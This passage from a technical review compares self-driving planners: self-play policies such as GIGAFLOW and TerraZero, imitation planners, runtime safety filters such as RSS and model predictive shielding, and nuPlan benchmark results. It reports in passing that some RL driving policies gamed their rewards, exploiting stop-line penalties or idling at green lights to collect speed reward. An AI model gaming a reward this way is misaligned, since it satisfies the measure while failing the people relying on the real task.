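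GIGAFLOW gives each copy of its driving policy different reward weights, because training among identical drivers would be poor preparation for real streets. For example, the penalty for crossing a stop line at a red light varies from 0 to 1, and a copy with a value near zero will probably run the light. Each copy observes its own weights but not the others', so it can't tell whether an oncoming driver is cautious or reckless. The simulator also makes up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

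The policy trained without human driving data. It practised on altered versions of eight maps for 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, which took under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Most of this driving was uneventful, and the training algorithm discarded about 80% of it because the outcome was close to what the critic had predicted. The policy's skills developed gradually. In a test where road closures forced three streams of traffic to merge without lights, early versions managed only the right turn, while the fully trained policy also completed the unprotected left turns and U-turns reliably.

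In a long final test, the policy averaged over 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents, counting any collision or departure from the road. For reference, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention that Americans drive about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, and that an estimate for San Francisco, in a narrower setting, is as low as 24,800 km per crash. These figures aren't really comparable, because the simulated cars had perfect perception, the researchers had removed the random disturbances in how the cars moved, and the policy made 15 decisions a second instead of about three. Most importantly, all 50 cars in each world were copies of the same policy with their weights set for careful driving, so the result shows only that the policy very rarely has incidents when driving among copies of itself.

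There is better evidence that GIGAFLOW's policy can handle other drivers. It beat specialised planners on three public benchmarks without training on their scenarios. Two of the benchmarks, including nuPlan, use maps of real streets that the policy was not trained on. However, these results may be hard to reproduce. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) applied similar ideas to a map of Tartu in Estonia, and its policies performed worse than GIGAFLOW's. This was partly because they exploited the reward at stop lines and relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate.

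Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked only in simulation and left out most of perception. *DriveZero* goes beyond simulation. Xiaomi trained a version with self-play, put it on a small fleet, and demonstrated it on a crowded urban road. The demonstration shows that such a policy can drive a real car, but it was far too short to estimate a crash rate.

### Recovering from a bad position

If compounding error is a problem for cloned planners, they should do worst when the car is already off course. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of DrivoR, a camera-based end-to-end model. One was trained to clone human driving, and the other learned through self-play, with no human trajectories as targets.

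Self-play directly from images would have taken too much computing, so the researchers first trained a small teacher model by reinforcement learning on an exact description of each scene. DrivoR then drove every vehicle in a simplified world in which cars and pedestrians are plain boxes. In each situation DrivoR reached, the teacher supplied the trajectory it should have chosen, as in DAgger. Finally, they adapted the perception part of the network to real camera images and left the planning part unchanged.

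The models were tested on NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark built from real driving data. It scores plans that start from recorded positions and plans that start from positions displaced from the recorded path. DrivoR has a simple form that outputs one trajectory and a stronger form that chooses among 64.

| Model | Training | Recorded positions | Displaced positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trajectory | Cloning | 65.2 | 38.4 |
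| One trajectory | Self-play | 60.9 | 45.5 |
| 64 proposals | Cloning | 80.9 | 59.4 |
| 64 proposals | Self-play | 77.8 | 63.5 |

As expected from the theory, the cloned models did better where humans had driven, and the self-play models did better elsewhere. In one example near the edge of the road, the self-play model slowed and steered back towards its lane, while the cloned model steered too little and drifted off.

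Results were similar in closed-loop driving. On HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real scenes in realistic images, the stronger model scored 38.5 with self-play and 35.7 with cloning, while the simpler model scored 33.2 and 20.7. In the most extreme scenarios, where other vehicles actively try to cause collisions, the cloned version of the stronger model scored higher, by 32.5 to 21.6. Rowe and colleagues inspected these runs and found that the cloned model tended to drive fast and so outran the attackers, while the self-play model yielded and often got stuck. Over the whole test, the cloned model was travelling at 5.27 m/s on average when it collided, compared with 1.95 m/s for the self-play model. Getting stuck is still a failure, though, and in a city it can block other people.

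Most of the improvement came from training the model on its own mistakes, and a smaller part came from self-play, in which copies of the model drive the other cars. Rowe and colleagues compared three ways of training the simpler model in their simulator. Plain cloning scored 18.6 on HUGSIM, DAgger with only one learning car scored 30.1, and DAgger with the model driving all the cars scored 33.2.

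*DriveZero* used a teacher trained by reinforcement learning for a different purpose, to demonstrate the turns at a junction that the human driver in a recording didn't take. When the teacher's trajectories replaced the human ones for the same routes, the score of Xiaomi's camera-based planner on an earlier version of NAVSIM fell slightly, from 93.9 to 93.6. Adding the alternative routes raised it to 94.4.

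### Adding a little human driving

Self-play can also produce competent driving that people find hard to share a road with. A reward for arriving safely doesn't specify which side of the road to use, so copies of a policy trained together could settle on either. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained purely for reward may behave unpredictably around people and fail to coordinate with them. It uses a large model of human driving to pull self-play towards human habits.

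Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, asked how much human driving this requires. They cloned a small amount of it to make an "anchor" policy, froze the anchor, and then trained a new policy from scratch by self-play. The reward was deliberately bare: 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Training minimised

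PPO loss + λ × D_KL(anchor ‖ policy)

The second term measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the anchor's, and is zero if they match. The constant λ sets the term's weight. Training calculates the term in the situations that the new policy reaches, so it still pulls the policy towards human habits after the car has left the recorded path.

In tests among replayed human traffic, a policy trained with self-play and thirty minutes of human driving data caused a collision in 0.7% of scenarios, compared with 2.1% for self-play alone and 1.6% for an imitation-based model trained on 52 days of driving. Its collisions were also milder, with 2% involving a change in speed above 15 mph, compared with 23% for self-play alone. The policy trained without human data hurried through narrow gaps, while the one trained with it waited for others to pass and took an average of 64 steps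 to finish a scenario instead of 38.

The overall improvement is smaller than the collision figures suggest. With 30 minutes of human data, the car left the road in 1.4% of scenarios, up from 0.6%, and the share it completed without any failure hardly changed, at 96.8% compared with 96.7%. Fewer collisions in exchange for more road departures may still be better for pedestrians and other drivers. The imitation-based model caused more collisions than the anchored policy but was the most human-like on a standard measure of realism, at 0.755 against 0.725, so driving more like a human evidently doesn't always mean driving more safely.

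The human traffic in these tests was replayed from recordings, so it couldn't respond to the car. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that good results among replayed drivers may not carry over to real roads. In the 200 most difficult interactive scenarios, the anchored policies caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8% of cases.

### Measuring a policy nobody can read

None of these methods produces a planner that an engineer can check line by line, and the companies don't deny this. Hu credits the older modular design with interpretability and structured debugging. Notes from Elluswamy's 2025 talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, list interpretability and safety guarantees among the main challenges for a network that reduces about two billion pieces of input to a steering command and an acceleration command.

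Supporters reply that safety is a property of how a car behaves, which can be measured on a scale that no code review could match. Simulated driving in GIGAFLOW costs under $5 per million km, and researchers can run the same difficult merge a thousand times and examine each failure. On Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, the GIGAFLOW policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues watched all of them and judged that five were avoidable and the policy's fault. In the others, either the car already overlapped another road user, typically a pedestrian, when the scenario began, or a simulated driver did something the policy could not avoid, such as swerving into the car. The researchers were judging their own system, but they released the videos so that others could check.

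The experiment by Siu and colleagues supports this argument, since people who could read every rule still tended to approve rules that permitted failure. A learned policy can also have settings that people understand. In GIGAFLOW, an engineer can increase the penalty for running red lights without retraining, then measure how often the car still runs them.

But a measured rate applies only to the conditions of the measurement, however many kilometres it covers. Three million kilometres among careful copies is little evidence of how safe the driving would be around an impatient human driver, and the simplified world that Rowe and colleagues used contains no debris, unusual obstacles or bad weather.

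The effects of a repair are also harder to predict in a learned planner. An engineer who shortens the time gap in IDM can calculate how the car's behavior will change. Retraining a network to fix its left turns may also change how it behaves at crossings, so engineers have to repeat the measurements there. Motional finds difficult cases in its driving data, creates variations of them, retrains the planner, and tests it again in simulation and on the road.

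## The case for a learned driver with a separate safety check

Developers must repeat the measurements each time they retrain a network, because nothing outside the network limits what it can do. Some therefore add a runtime check, a separate component that tests each trajectory the learned planner proposes against a short list of conditions and can reject it. The planner still makes the judgements that are hard to write as rules, such as how far to creep into a junction. The check covers the few things the car must never do, such as driving into a space that another car occupies.

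If a separate check can keep the car safe, engineers only have to prove the safety of the check, not of the learned driver. Control engineers use the term "safety filter" for a runtime check that can also replace a plan it rejects. Borquez and Fisac (2026) state in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* that a filter keeps the vehicle safe whatever policy it guards, as long as the filter's assumptions hold. A company could then replace the network with a newer one and keep the old proof. Guan and colleagues expect practical end-to-end systems to need something like a safety filter, because most published papers on these systems report better benchmark results but offer no formal guarantees.

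A safety check can also correct faults that more training data would reinforce. Most drivers slow down at a stop sign without stopping completely, so a network that learns to predict human driving will learn the rolling stop, and more recordings will only strengthen that prediction. Mobileye's *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a set of slides by the company's chief executive and its technology chief, describes this as a preference for the "common & incorrect" over the "rare & correct". A written rule can require a full stop regardless of how most people drive.

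### Waymo's layer and Mobileye's formulas

Waymo and Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance chips and software, both defend this division of labour, but they build the check differently.

In December 2025, Waymo described a generative model that produces the car's trajectories and a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies them. In August 2026, Waymo called this layer non-negotiable for driverless operation at scale, arguing that it is hard to understand how a pure end-to-end system reaches its decisions. The layer is meant to act as a "hard backstop" if a proposed path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. He added that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a car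 can't start over after an error. The interview gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how far short those systems fell.

Waymo's AI-based layer uses reinforcement learning and reasoning techniques inspired by generative AI to enforce fixed physical limits and traffic law. This is sensible because a formula is enough to check whether a bend is too tight for the car's speed, but deciding whether the car has yielded properly to a hesitant pedestrian takes judgement. Waymo's description does not specify which decisions come from a formula and which from a trained model.

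Mobileye wants no generative model in the safety loop. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate components for sensing, planning and acting, many of them learned, together with hand-written formulas for safety principles that "don't need to be learned". The driving policy is still learned. According to Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026), it is trained through self-play on real road layouts, with billions of simulated hours generated overnight. A vision-language model offers guidance on unusual scenes but never outputs a trajectory, and formal safety layers govern safety-critical control. Mobileye also keeps an end-to-end output in its network as a redundant component, though it doesn't expect this output to be very reliable.

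Both companies would profit if regulators and carmakers accepted their arguments. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour Waymo, which has a head start over newer rivals with end-to-end models. Mobileye sells the chips and software for its design and projects a revenue pipeline of $24.5 billion over eight years. The Next Web reports that it also plans to run its own robotaxis. But the principle behind both companies' checks is public, so outsiders can examine it without trusting either company.

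### Monitor, fallback and switching rule

A safety filter needs a fallback, a monitor and a switching rule. The fallback is a driving policy simple enough to analyse, such as braking in the lane until the car stops. The monitor tests the network's proposals, and the switching rule determines from the result whether the car follows the network or the fallback. *AutoAgent0* (2026) puts a filter around an end-to-end driver. The car follows the network if the monitor accepts one of its proposals, and otherwise switches to the fallback, a recovery policy.

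A monitor that only looks for collisions in the next half second can miss a crash that is already unavoidable. A car travelling at 10 m/s that is six metres from a wall won't hit it within half a second, but it can no longer stop in time. The monitor therefore has to test whether the car could still avoid a crash after doing what the network proposes. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews three filters built on this idea. In two of them, a plan is valid if the car can follow the network for some time, then switch to the fallback, stay safe throughout, and end in a state where the fallback can keep it safe indefinitely.

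Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s with a stationary lorry 20 metres ahead. The fallback brakes at 4 m/s², so it needs 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 metres to stop. The monitor runs every half second, and every plan the network produces keeps the car at 10 m/s.

- At 20 metres, the proposal would leave the car 15 metres from the lorry. The fallback could still stop it from there, so the monitor accepts.
- At 15 metres, the same proposal would leave only 10 metres. The monitor rejects it, and the fallback brakes at once, stopping the car 2.5 metres short of the lorry.

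The car can rely on its fallback at 15 metres because the monitor confirmed half a second earlier that it would work from there. The monitor accepts a step only if a working fallback will be available at the end of it, so a car that starts with a working fallback always has one, however bad the network's proposals are.

This method is called model predictive shielding, and it either accepts the network's command or replaces it. Filters based on control barrier functions can adjust the command instead. They limit how quickly the car may approach an unsafe state and pick the command within that limit that is closest to the network's.

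*Physical AI* (2026) lists what a filter needs in practice, including up-to-date estimates of the car's state, corrective actions the car can carry out, and enough lead time for sensing and switching. These conditions are easy to violate. If the switch in the example took 0.3 seconds that the monitor hadn't allowed for, the car would travel another three metres before braking and hit the lorry at about 2 m/s. A filter also needs a rule for returning control to the network, or control may switch back and forth between them.

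### Checking everywhere a pedestrian could go

Unlike the lorry in the example, pedestrians and other cars move. Reachability analysis accounts for this by calculating every state they could reach in a given time, under assumed limits on how they move. If a pedestrian at the kerb can run at up to 3 m/s, after two seconds they could be anywhere within six metres. A trajectory passes the check only if it keeps the car out of that whole region at that moment.

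The region grows quickly. After four seconds its radius is 12 metres, enough to span most streets, and a car that had to avoid all of it might never get past a busy pavement. Practical systems shrink the region by assuming that people mostly obey the law. *SanDRA* (2025), which checks driving decisions made by a large language model, accounts for the legally feasible movements of other road users and for measurement error. It then computes which states the car can reach while carrying out the chosen action and obeying traffic rules. In parallel, it computes a fail-safe manoeuvre that leaves the car in a state that remains safe indefinitely.

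Exact reachability analysis is also slow, and Kim and colleagues consider it too computationally demanding to run in real time on systems with many interacting variables. Filters like the one in the lorry example avoid most of this computation by simulating one fallback manoeuvre instead of every possible future. They therefore sometimes miss other manoeuvres that would be safe.

### A following distance with a proof

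The best-known formula for a runtime check in driving comes from Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, as a mathematical reading of the legal duty to take reasonable care. It doesn't promise that the car will never be in a collision, since a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from hitting it. The promise is that the car will never cause one. RSS formalises five rules of common sense:

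1. Don't hit someone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

The first rule leads to a minimum following distance. In the worst case that RSS considers, the car in front brakes as hard as the model allows. The car behind keeps accelerating until it responds, and then brakes no harder than the model requires. The rear car must still stop in time:

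d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its greatest possible acceleration during that time. The braking rates of the rear and front cars are b_r and b_f. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

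Suppose both cars are travelling at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h. The response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s², the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s². Then:

d = 7 + 0.25 + 28.125 − 12.25 ≈ 23.1 m

The proof that this distance is enough works like the lorry example. If the gap falls below d, the rear car must begin braking within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The gap was safe until then, so by definition the car has room to stop. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof of this for motion along the lane, and a way of turning the proved model into code that keeps the guarantee. The calculation also takes little computation, because the car can apply RSS to each surrounding vehicle separately and obey the strictest resulting limit on its acceleration.

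But the answer depends heavily on how hard each car is assumed to brake:

| Rear car brakes at | Front car brakes at | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 10.9 m |
| 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 19.0 m |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 23.1 m |
| 4 m/s² | no limit (stops dead) | 35.4 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 13.8 m |

If engineers assume the front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² and it brakes at 8 m/s², the proof no longer applies. A car that followed at 19 metres and did only what RSS requires could hit the front car at about 5.7 m/s, or 21 km/h. Assuming extremely hard braking avoids this, but the car then has to act as if anything ahead could stop instantly, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values, because setting them means deciding what drivers may assume about each other.

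RSS's numbers are easier to justify than Mosaic's unexplained scoring weights because they describe something physical. A regulator can measure how hard cars brake on dry and wet roads, and decide what share of emergency stops the braking assumption has to cover.

### Faulty perception

RSS takes the gap and both speeds as given. If perception software reports a gap of 25 metres when the true gap is 20, the car passes the check while following three metres too closely. If the software misses the other car altogether, RSS has no gap to check. A filter that uses the same perception software as the planner can't catch these errors, and this is probably the most serious objection to the approach.

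Mobileye accepts the point and treats the two kinds of failure separately. RSS is supposed to guarantee that the driving policy never causes an accident, while for perception Mobileye aims only to make dangerous errors very rare. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes the method, in which one set of software builds a complete model of the surroundings from cameras alone and another builds its own from radar and lidar.

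If the subsystems give different answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether to brake hard, the car can follow the majority of three. That doesn't work for questions such as where the lane runs, because three systems may give three different answers. Mobileye therefore uses an arrangement called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The primary system gives an answer, the guardian checks only whether that answer is acceptable, and the car uses the fallback system's answer if the guardian rejects it.

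According to a theorem in the company's slides, if each of the three systems fails independently with probability ε, the combination fails with a probability of order ε². This is because it fails only if at least two of the systems do, which has a probability of about 3ε². If ε is one in a thousand, that is about three in a million.

All of this gain depends on the three systems failing independently. Suppose that once in 10,000 cases something makes all three fail at once, such as dense spray or an object that was in none of their training data. The combination then fails at least that often, which is over thirty times more than the theorem suggests. Separate sensors make shared failures less likely, since fog that blinds a camera may not affect radar. They help less if the systems have similar gaps because they learned from similar data.

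Waymo's design raises the same concern. According to the company's December 2025 account, one component, the World Decoder, generates both the car's trajectories and signals for validating them. If the validation layer relies on those signals, the planner and the check could both miss an object that is absent from the shared representation. Waymo calls the layer independent, and it may have other inputs, but a separate component isn't necessarily independent in the sense that the theorem requires.

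A trained check can also make mistakes. Hu and colleagues list as an open problem that a validator judging a model's decisions against rules in ordinary language may misinterpret the rules or hallucinate. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) includes a test of a learned safety filter in robot control. The filter overrode commands that appeared unsafe, yet only 46.4% of 1,000 runs stayed safe. This is weak evidence about Waymo's layer, which guards a different machine and has had far more development. But it shows that a learned filter can intervene regularly and still provide poor protection, so a company that uses one needs safety evidence for both the filter and the planner.

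### When others break the assumptions

Even with perfect perception, the guarantee covers only the behaviour the filter's designers assumed. Suppose a self-driving car is following at the RSS distance of 23.1 metres when another driver cuts in eight metres ahead. The gap is now too small, through no fault of the self-driving car. RSS requires the car to brake, but doesn't guarantee that braking will prevent a collision.

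Some filters can fail completely at such a moment. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that if engineers choose an unsuitable barrier function, an aggressive cut-in can leave the filter with no command that satisfies its constraints. Filters built around a tested fallback reduce this risk by keeping the car in states from which the fallback works, though again only under stated assumptions about how everyone moves. Hu and colleagues add that the problem is harder for filters that learn their constraints from driving data, because the data contain no example of a safe action in an unfamiliar situation, and it is difficult to prove that a safe action will remain available.

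Defenders of runtime checks can reply that all driving depends on assumptions about other people. RSS at least expresses them as numbers, so investigators can check after a crash whether the other driver exceeded them. A network's driving also depends on such assumptions, but nobody can find them by inspecting its parameters.

### The price of caution

A strict check will sometimes stop a car that was in no danger. In the lorry example, with the car 15 metres away, suppose the network now plans to hold its speed for half a second and then brake at 6 m/s². The car would stop 1.7 metres short of the lorry, which is uncomfortable but safe. Model predictive shielding would still reject the plan, because after half a second the gentler fallback could no longer stop the car in time.

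Kim and colleagues identify this as a structural weakness of filters with a fallback, which judge safety by whether the fallback would work, even if the network would have managed without it. One of the filters they review, gatekeeper, reduces the problem by considering switching to the fallback at later times. In the example, it would accept the network's plan because the car can follow it all the way to a standstill. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the network drive in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in others. However, the extra freedom depends on the network braking as predicted. If the network changed its plan half a second later, the fallback would need 12.5 metres to stop and have only 10.

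Needless braking can cause a rear-end crash or strand the car in a junction. Mobileye gives the example of a residential street with parked cars on both sides. The safest car would creep along in case a child on an electric bike shot out, but no human drives like that, and traffic behind it would come to a halt. Mobileye argues that a safer driving policy isn't always a better one, so society has to decide what level of risk is reasonable.

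Giving the safety check more information can reduce unnecessary emergency stops. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), researchers introduced faults in obstacle detection and let the safety layer use lane information from the learned part of the system. The layer could then recognise that many of the affected obstacles were outside the car's lane, so it made far fewer emergency stops and often just released the throttle instead. The researchers also sent information from the safety layer to the planner. In the nuPlan simulator, the planner sometimes changed lanes early enough to avoid an emergency stop, and 29 of 39 runs reached the end of the route. In a comparable test in the CARLA simulator, every run ended early because the planner replanned too late or not at all.

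These results show that a completely separate check brakes for things the planner correctly ignores, while a check that uses the planner's information can repeat its mistakes. The safety layer in this work could use learned lane information only under restrictions. This is a reasonable compromise, but someone has to show that the restrictions are sufficient.

A safety check also catches only the kinds of faults it is designed to detect. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands, such as one to skip a required checkpoint or enter a restricted area. Two standard filters that checked only for collisions and similar dangers detected none of these faults. With one of them, the car completed 44% of its trips, the same as with no filter. A monitor that predicted whether the car could still complete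 its trip raised this to 73%, over 108 runs for each method. For a robotaxi, a similar fault might be a collision-free plan that leads into a street firefighters have closed.

### When the filter does the driving

A good safety filter can prevent so many crashes that a crash count no longer reveals a bad planner. Borquez and Fisac trained an end-to-end policy to drive simulated small-scale racing cars on tracks with gentle left-hand corners, then tested it on tracks with sharp corners in both directions. The policy crashed in 45 of 60 laps without a filter and completed all 60 with one.

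This is dangerous if conditions then leave the range that the filter was designed for, because the car loses its guarantee while relying on a planner that was never competent. One remedy is to record every intervention and to test the planner in simulation with the filter switched off. Interventions are far more common than crashes, so they give engineers much more data, but they are an imperfect substitute for crash counts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a similar point about counting how often human safety drivers take over, arguing that the number of near-accidents may not predict the number of accidents in rare, difficult cases.

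Borquez and Fisac propose a different use for the planner's weaknesses, which is to make the filter stricter when the policy is less trustworthy. Their filter considers three rescue manoeuvres, braking straight ahead, hard left or hard right, and measures the clearance h that the best of them would leave. It then requires

h(next step) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

With a clearance of two metres and γ = 0.55, the filter lets the next command reduce the clearance to no less than 0.9 metres. With γ = 0.08, the minimum is 1.84 metres, so the filter intervenes much earlier. The filter sets γ using a second network that reconstructs the policy's observations. This network reconstructs unfamiliar scenes badly, so a large error indicates that the policy was not trained on similar scenes, and the filter lowers γ.

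The researchers tested the filters with the tyre grip they were designed for, and again with much less grip, without updating the filters to reflect the change.

| Filter | Crashes, expected grip | Average lap | Crashes, low grip | Average lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 of 60 | 23.6 s | 60 of 60 | – |
| Permissive (γ = 0.55) | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 of 60 | 31.9 s |
| Strict (γ = 0.08) | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
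| Adjusted to confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

With the expected grip, every filter prevented crashes, as the theory predicts, and the adjusted filter was about as fast as the permissive one. With low grip, the theory no longer guaranteed safety with any of them. The car crashed in a sixth of the laps with the permissive filter, while the adjusted filter prevented crashes as well as the strict one and was half a second faster. All the filters slowed the car. The few laps that the policy completed without a filter were over six seconds faster.

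The adjusted filter also worked partly by luck. Its measure of confidence can't detect a slippery surface. Confidence fell at the sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and those happened to be the places where low grip was most dangerous. On a familiar straight road with a patch of ice, confidence would stay high and the filter would remain permissive.

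## Which kind of planner drives more safely in simulation

Most direct comparisons of rule-based, learned and hybrid planners come from nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded driving. The recordings cover 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, with no night driving or heavy rain (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024, *Towards learning-based planning*).

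### How nuPlan scores a drive

Each scenario starts from a moment in a recording and lasts 15 seconds. The planner drives the car, and nuPlan calculates a score:

score = (collision × road area × direction × minimum progress) × (5T + 5P + 4S + 2C) / 16

Each term in the first bracket is a gate that is 1 if the car passes and 0 if it fails, though the collision and direction gates can also be 0.5. The collision gate counts only collisions that are the car's fault. In the second bracket, T is 1 if the time to collision never gets too short, P is the car's progress along the route compared with the human driver's, S is compliance with the speed limit, and C is comfort.

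Suppose the car completes the unprotected left turn safely and within the speed limit, but brakes too sharply for comfort and covers only 80% of the human's distance. It scores (5 + 4 + 4 + 0)/16 ≈ 0.81. It would score 0 if it hit the oncoming car or waited at the line so long that it failed the progress gate.

The usual test set, Val14, has 1,118 scenarios of 14 types, such as starting a left turn or waiting for a pedestrian. A planner's result is its average score multiplied by 100. In the reactive version, the surrounding vehicles follow IDM, the one-equation driver model. Pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements in both versions, because Karnchanachari and colleagues considered their behaviour too hard to model.

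### What overtook PDM-Closed

In 2023, *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* reported that the rule-based planner PDM-Closed, which picks the best of 15 IDM trajectories, scored 93 on Val14 in non-reactive traffic and 92 in reactive traffic. The best learned planner tested scored 73 and 72. Even plain IDM, which follows the centre of its lane, scored higher, with 76 and 77. A version of PDM-Closed with a learned component won that year's nuPlan challenge, but the component did not affect the driving, because it changed only the part of the plan beyond two seconds and nuPlan's controller uses only the first two.

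Those learned planners all came from imitation learning, and both imitation and reinforcement learning have improved since.

| Planner | Type | Non-reactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 82.4 |
| FlowDrive | Imitation | 91.2 | 85.4 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| GIGAFLOW | Self-play | – | 93.8 |
| TerraZero | Self-play | – | 94.2 |
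| Mosaic | Hybrid | 95.6 | 94.2 |

The scores for CaRL and TerraZero come from their developers, and Le Large and colleagues report the rest. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, since published reactive scores for Diffusion Planner alone range from 82.4 to 82.8.

Diffusion Planner starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a trajectory. FlowDrive uses a related method and corrects for the imbalance in driving data. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) use a simple reward based on the share of the route the policy completes. Faults such as speeding reduce the reward, and a collision ends the drive. They found that a popular earlier reward, which favoured driving at the right speed, taught some policies to wait at green lights until they turned red, because the right speed at a red light is zero and the policies could easily collect reward by standing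 still.

The vehicle software company Applied Intuition developed TerraZero. Like GIGAFLOW, it learned by self-play without human driving data. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, trained it on real street maps from nuPlan's four cities and added construction zones, crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians. Some of the surrounding cars followed IDM. TerraZero's training therefore resembled Val14 more closely than GIGAFLOW's did, because GIGAFLOW had never trained on those maps.

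In reactive traffic, two self-play policies and a hybrid have overtaken PDM-Closed, but the planners trained only by imitation have not. One of the newest, *ExecDiffuser* (2026), scores about 87. Imitation planners' scores fall the most between non-reactive and reactive traffic. Diffusion Planner's score drops by more than seven points, while those of PDM-Closed and CaRL each drop by less than one. *DriveMLP* (2026) suggests that an imitation planner learns which actions human drivers took when the surrounding cars were in given positions, and that this relationship no longer holds once those cars respond to the planner's own moves.

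### Does the benchmark favour written rules?

Another possible explanation for that drop is that the reactive traffic follows the same equation that PDM-Closed is built on, and real drivers don't. PDM-Closed's own developers call this traffic unrealistically passive because it sticks to the centre of its lane.

In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced the IDM cars with cars driven by a network trained on recorded traffic. The new cars edge around obstacles, change lanes and give way at junctions. The team then retested several planners on two smaller sets of nuPlan scenarios, one random and one hard. PlanTF in the table is the imitation planner from *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*.

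| Planner | Random, IDM traffic | Random, learned traffic | Hard, IDM traffic | Hard, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |

On the random scenarios, PDM-Closed stayed ahead, but its lead over Diffusion Planner shrank from 8.4 points to 2.1. On the hard ones, the order reversed, and Diffusion Planner avoided a zero score in 84% of scenarios, compared with 81% for PDM-Closed. However, the score of an older learned planner, which plans from an image of the map, fell slightly in the learned traffic on both sets.

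The reversal on the hard set is weaker evidence against rule-based planners than it looks, because its creators chose scenarios in which PDM-Closed did badly. Ghosh and colleagues found that many of these scenarios require only a lane change. Their rule-based planner RAD, which can change lanes unlike PDM-Closed, scored 80.5 on the same set in IDM traffic.

The learned traffic may also favour imitation. Only the vehicles that interact most with the self-driving car follow the learned model. The rest repeat their recorded movements, so a planner that drives like the recorded human fits in easily. Replaying the human's path scored 75.9 on the random set in IDM traffic but 94.3 in the learned traffic, more than any planner tested.

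*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested PDM-Closed in a different simulator with eight kinds of traffic, including IDM cars, replayed recordings, and self-play policies set to be aggressive or cautious. It used 1,000 random scenarios and 1,000 chosen for heavy interaction. If sharing a driving rule with the traffic helped PDM-Closed much, it should have done unusually well among IDM cars, but its scores there were close to its averages across all eight kinds of traffic: 63.7 compared with 61.9 on the random scenarios, and 24.0 compared with 26.1 on the interactive ones.

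Familiar traffic helped the self-play policy much more. On the interactive scenarios, it scored 59.5 among copies of itself, 46.7 among IDM cars and 38.8 among replayed recordings. The policy was simple, and its training varied the surrounding drivers much less than GIGAFLOW's or TerraZero's did.

The choice of scenarios affected which planner did better more than the choice of traffic did. In all eight kinds of traffic, PDM-Closed beat the self-play policy on the random scenarios and lost to it on the interactive ones. Its low scores on the interactive scenarios don't necessarily mean it crashed, because a car that never reaches its goal also scores zero, and many of the goals required a lane change.

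PDM-Closed may also have an advantage because it uses a near copy of the benchmark's score. Look built a lattice planner that follows the mapped route and uses its own cost function. It scored 90.0 on Val14 in non-reactive traffic and 90.4 in reactive traffic, only 2.8 and 1.7 points behind PDM-Closed. The planners also differ in other ways, and Look tuned the cost weights against the official score on 84 training scenarios. But a rule-based planner evidently doesn't need to copy the metric to beat imitation planners in IDM traffic.

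### Textbook planners with learned perception

Written rules may do well only when given nuPlan's perfect description of the scene, and a learned planner may cope better with the errors of real perception. In November 2026, Look tested this with UniAD, the 2023 end-to-end model whose perception produces a readable list of objects.

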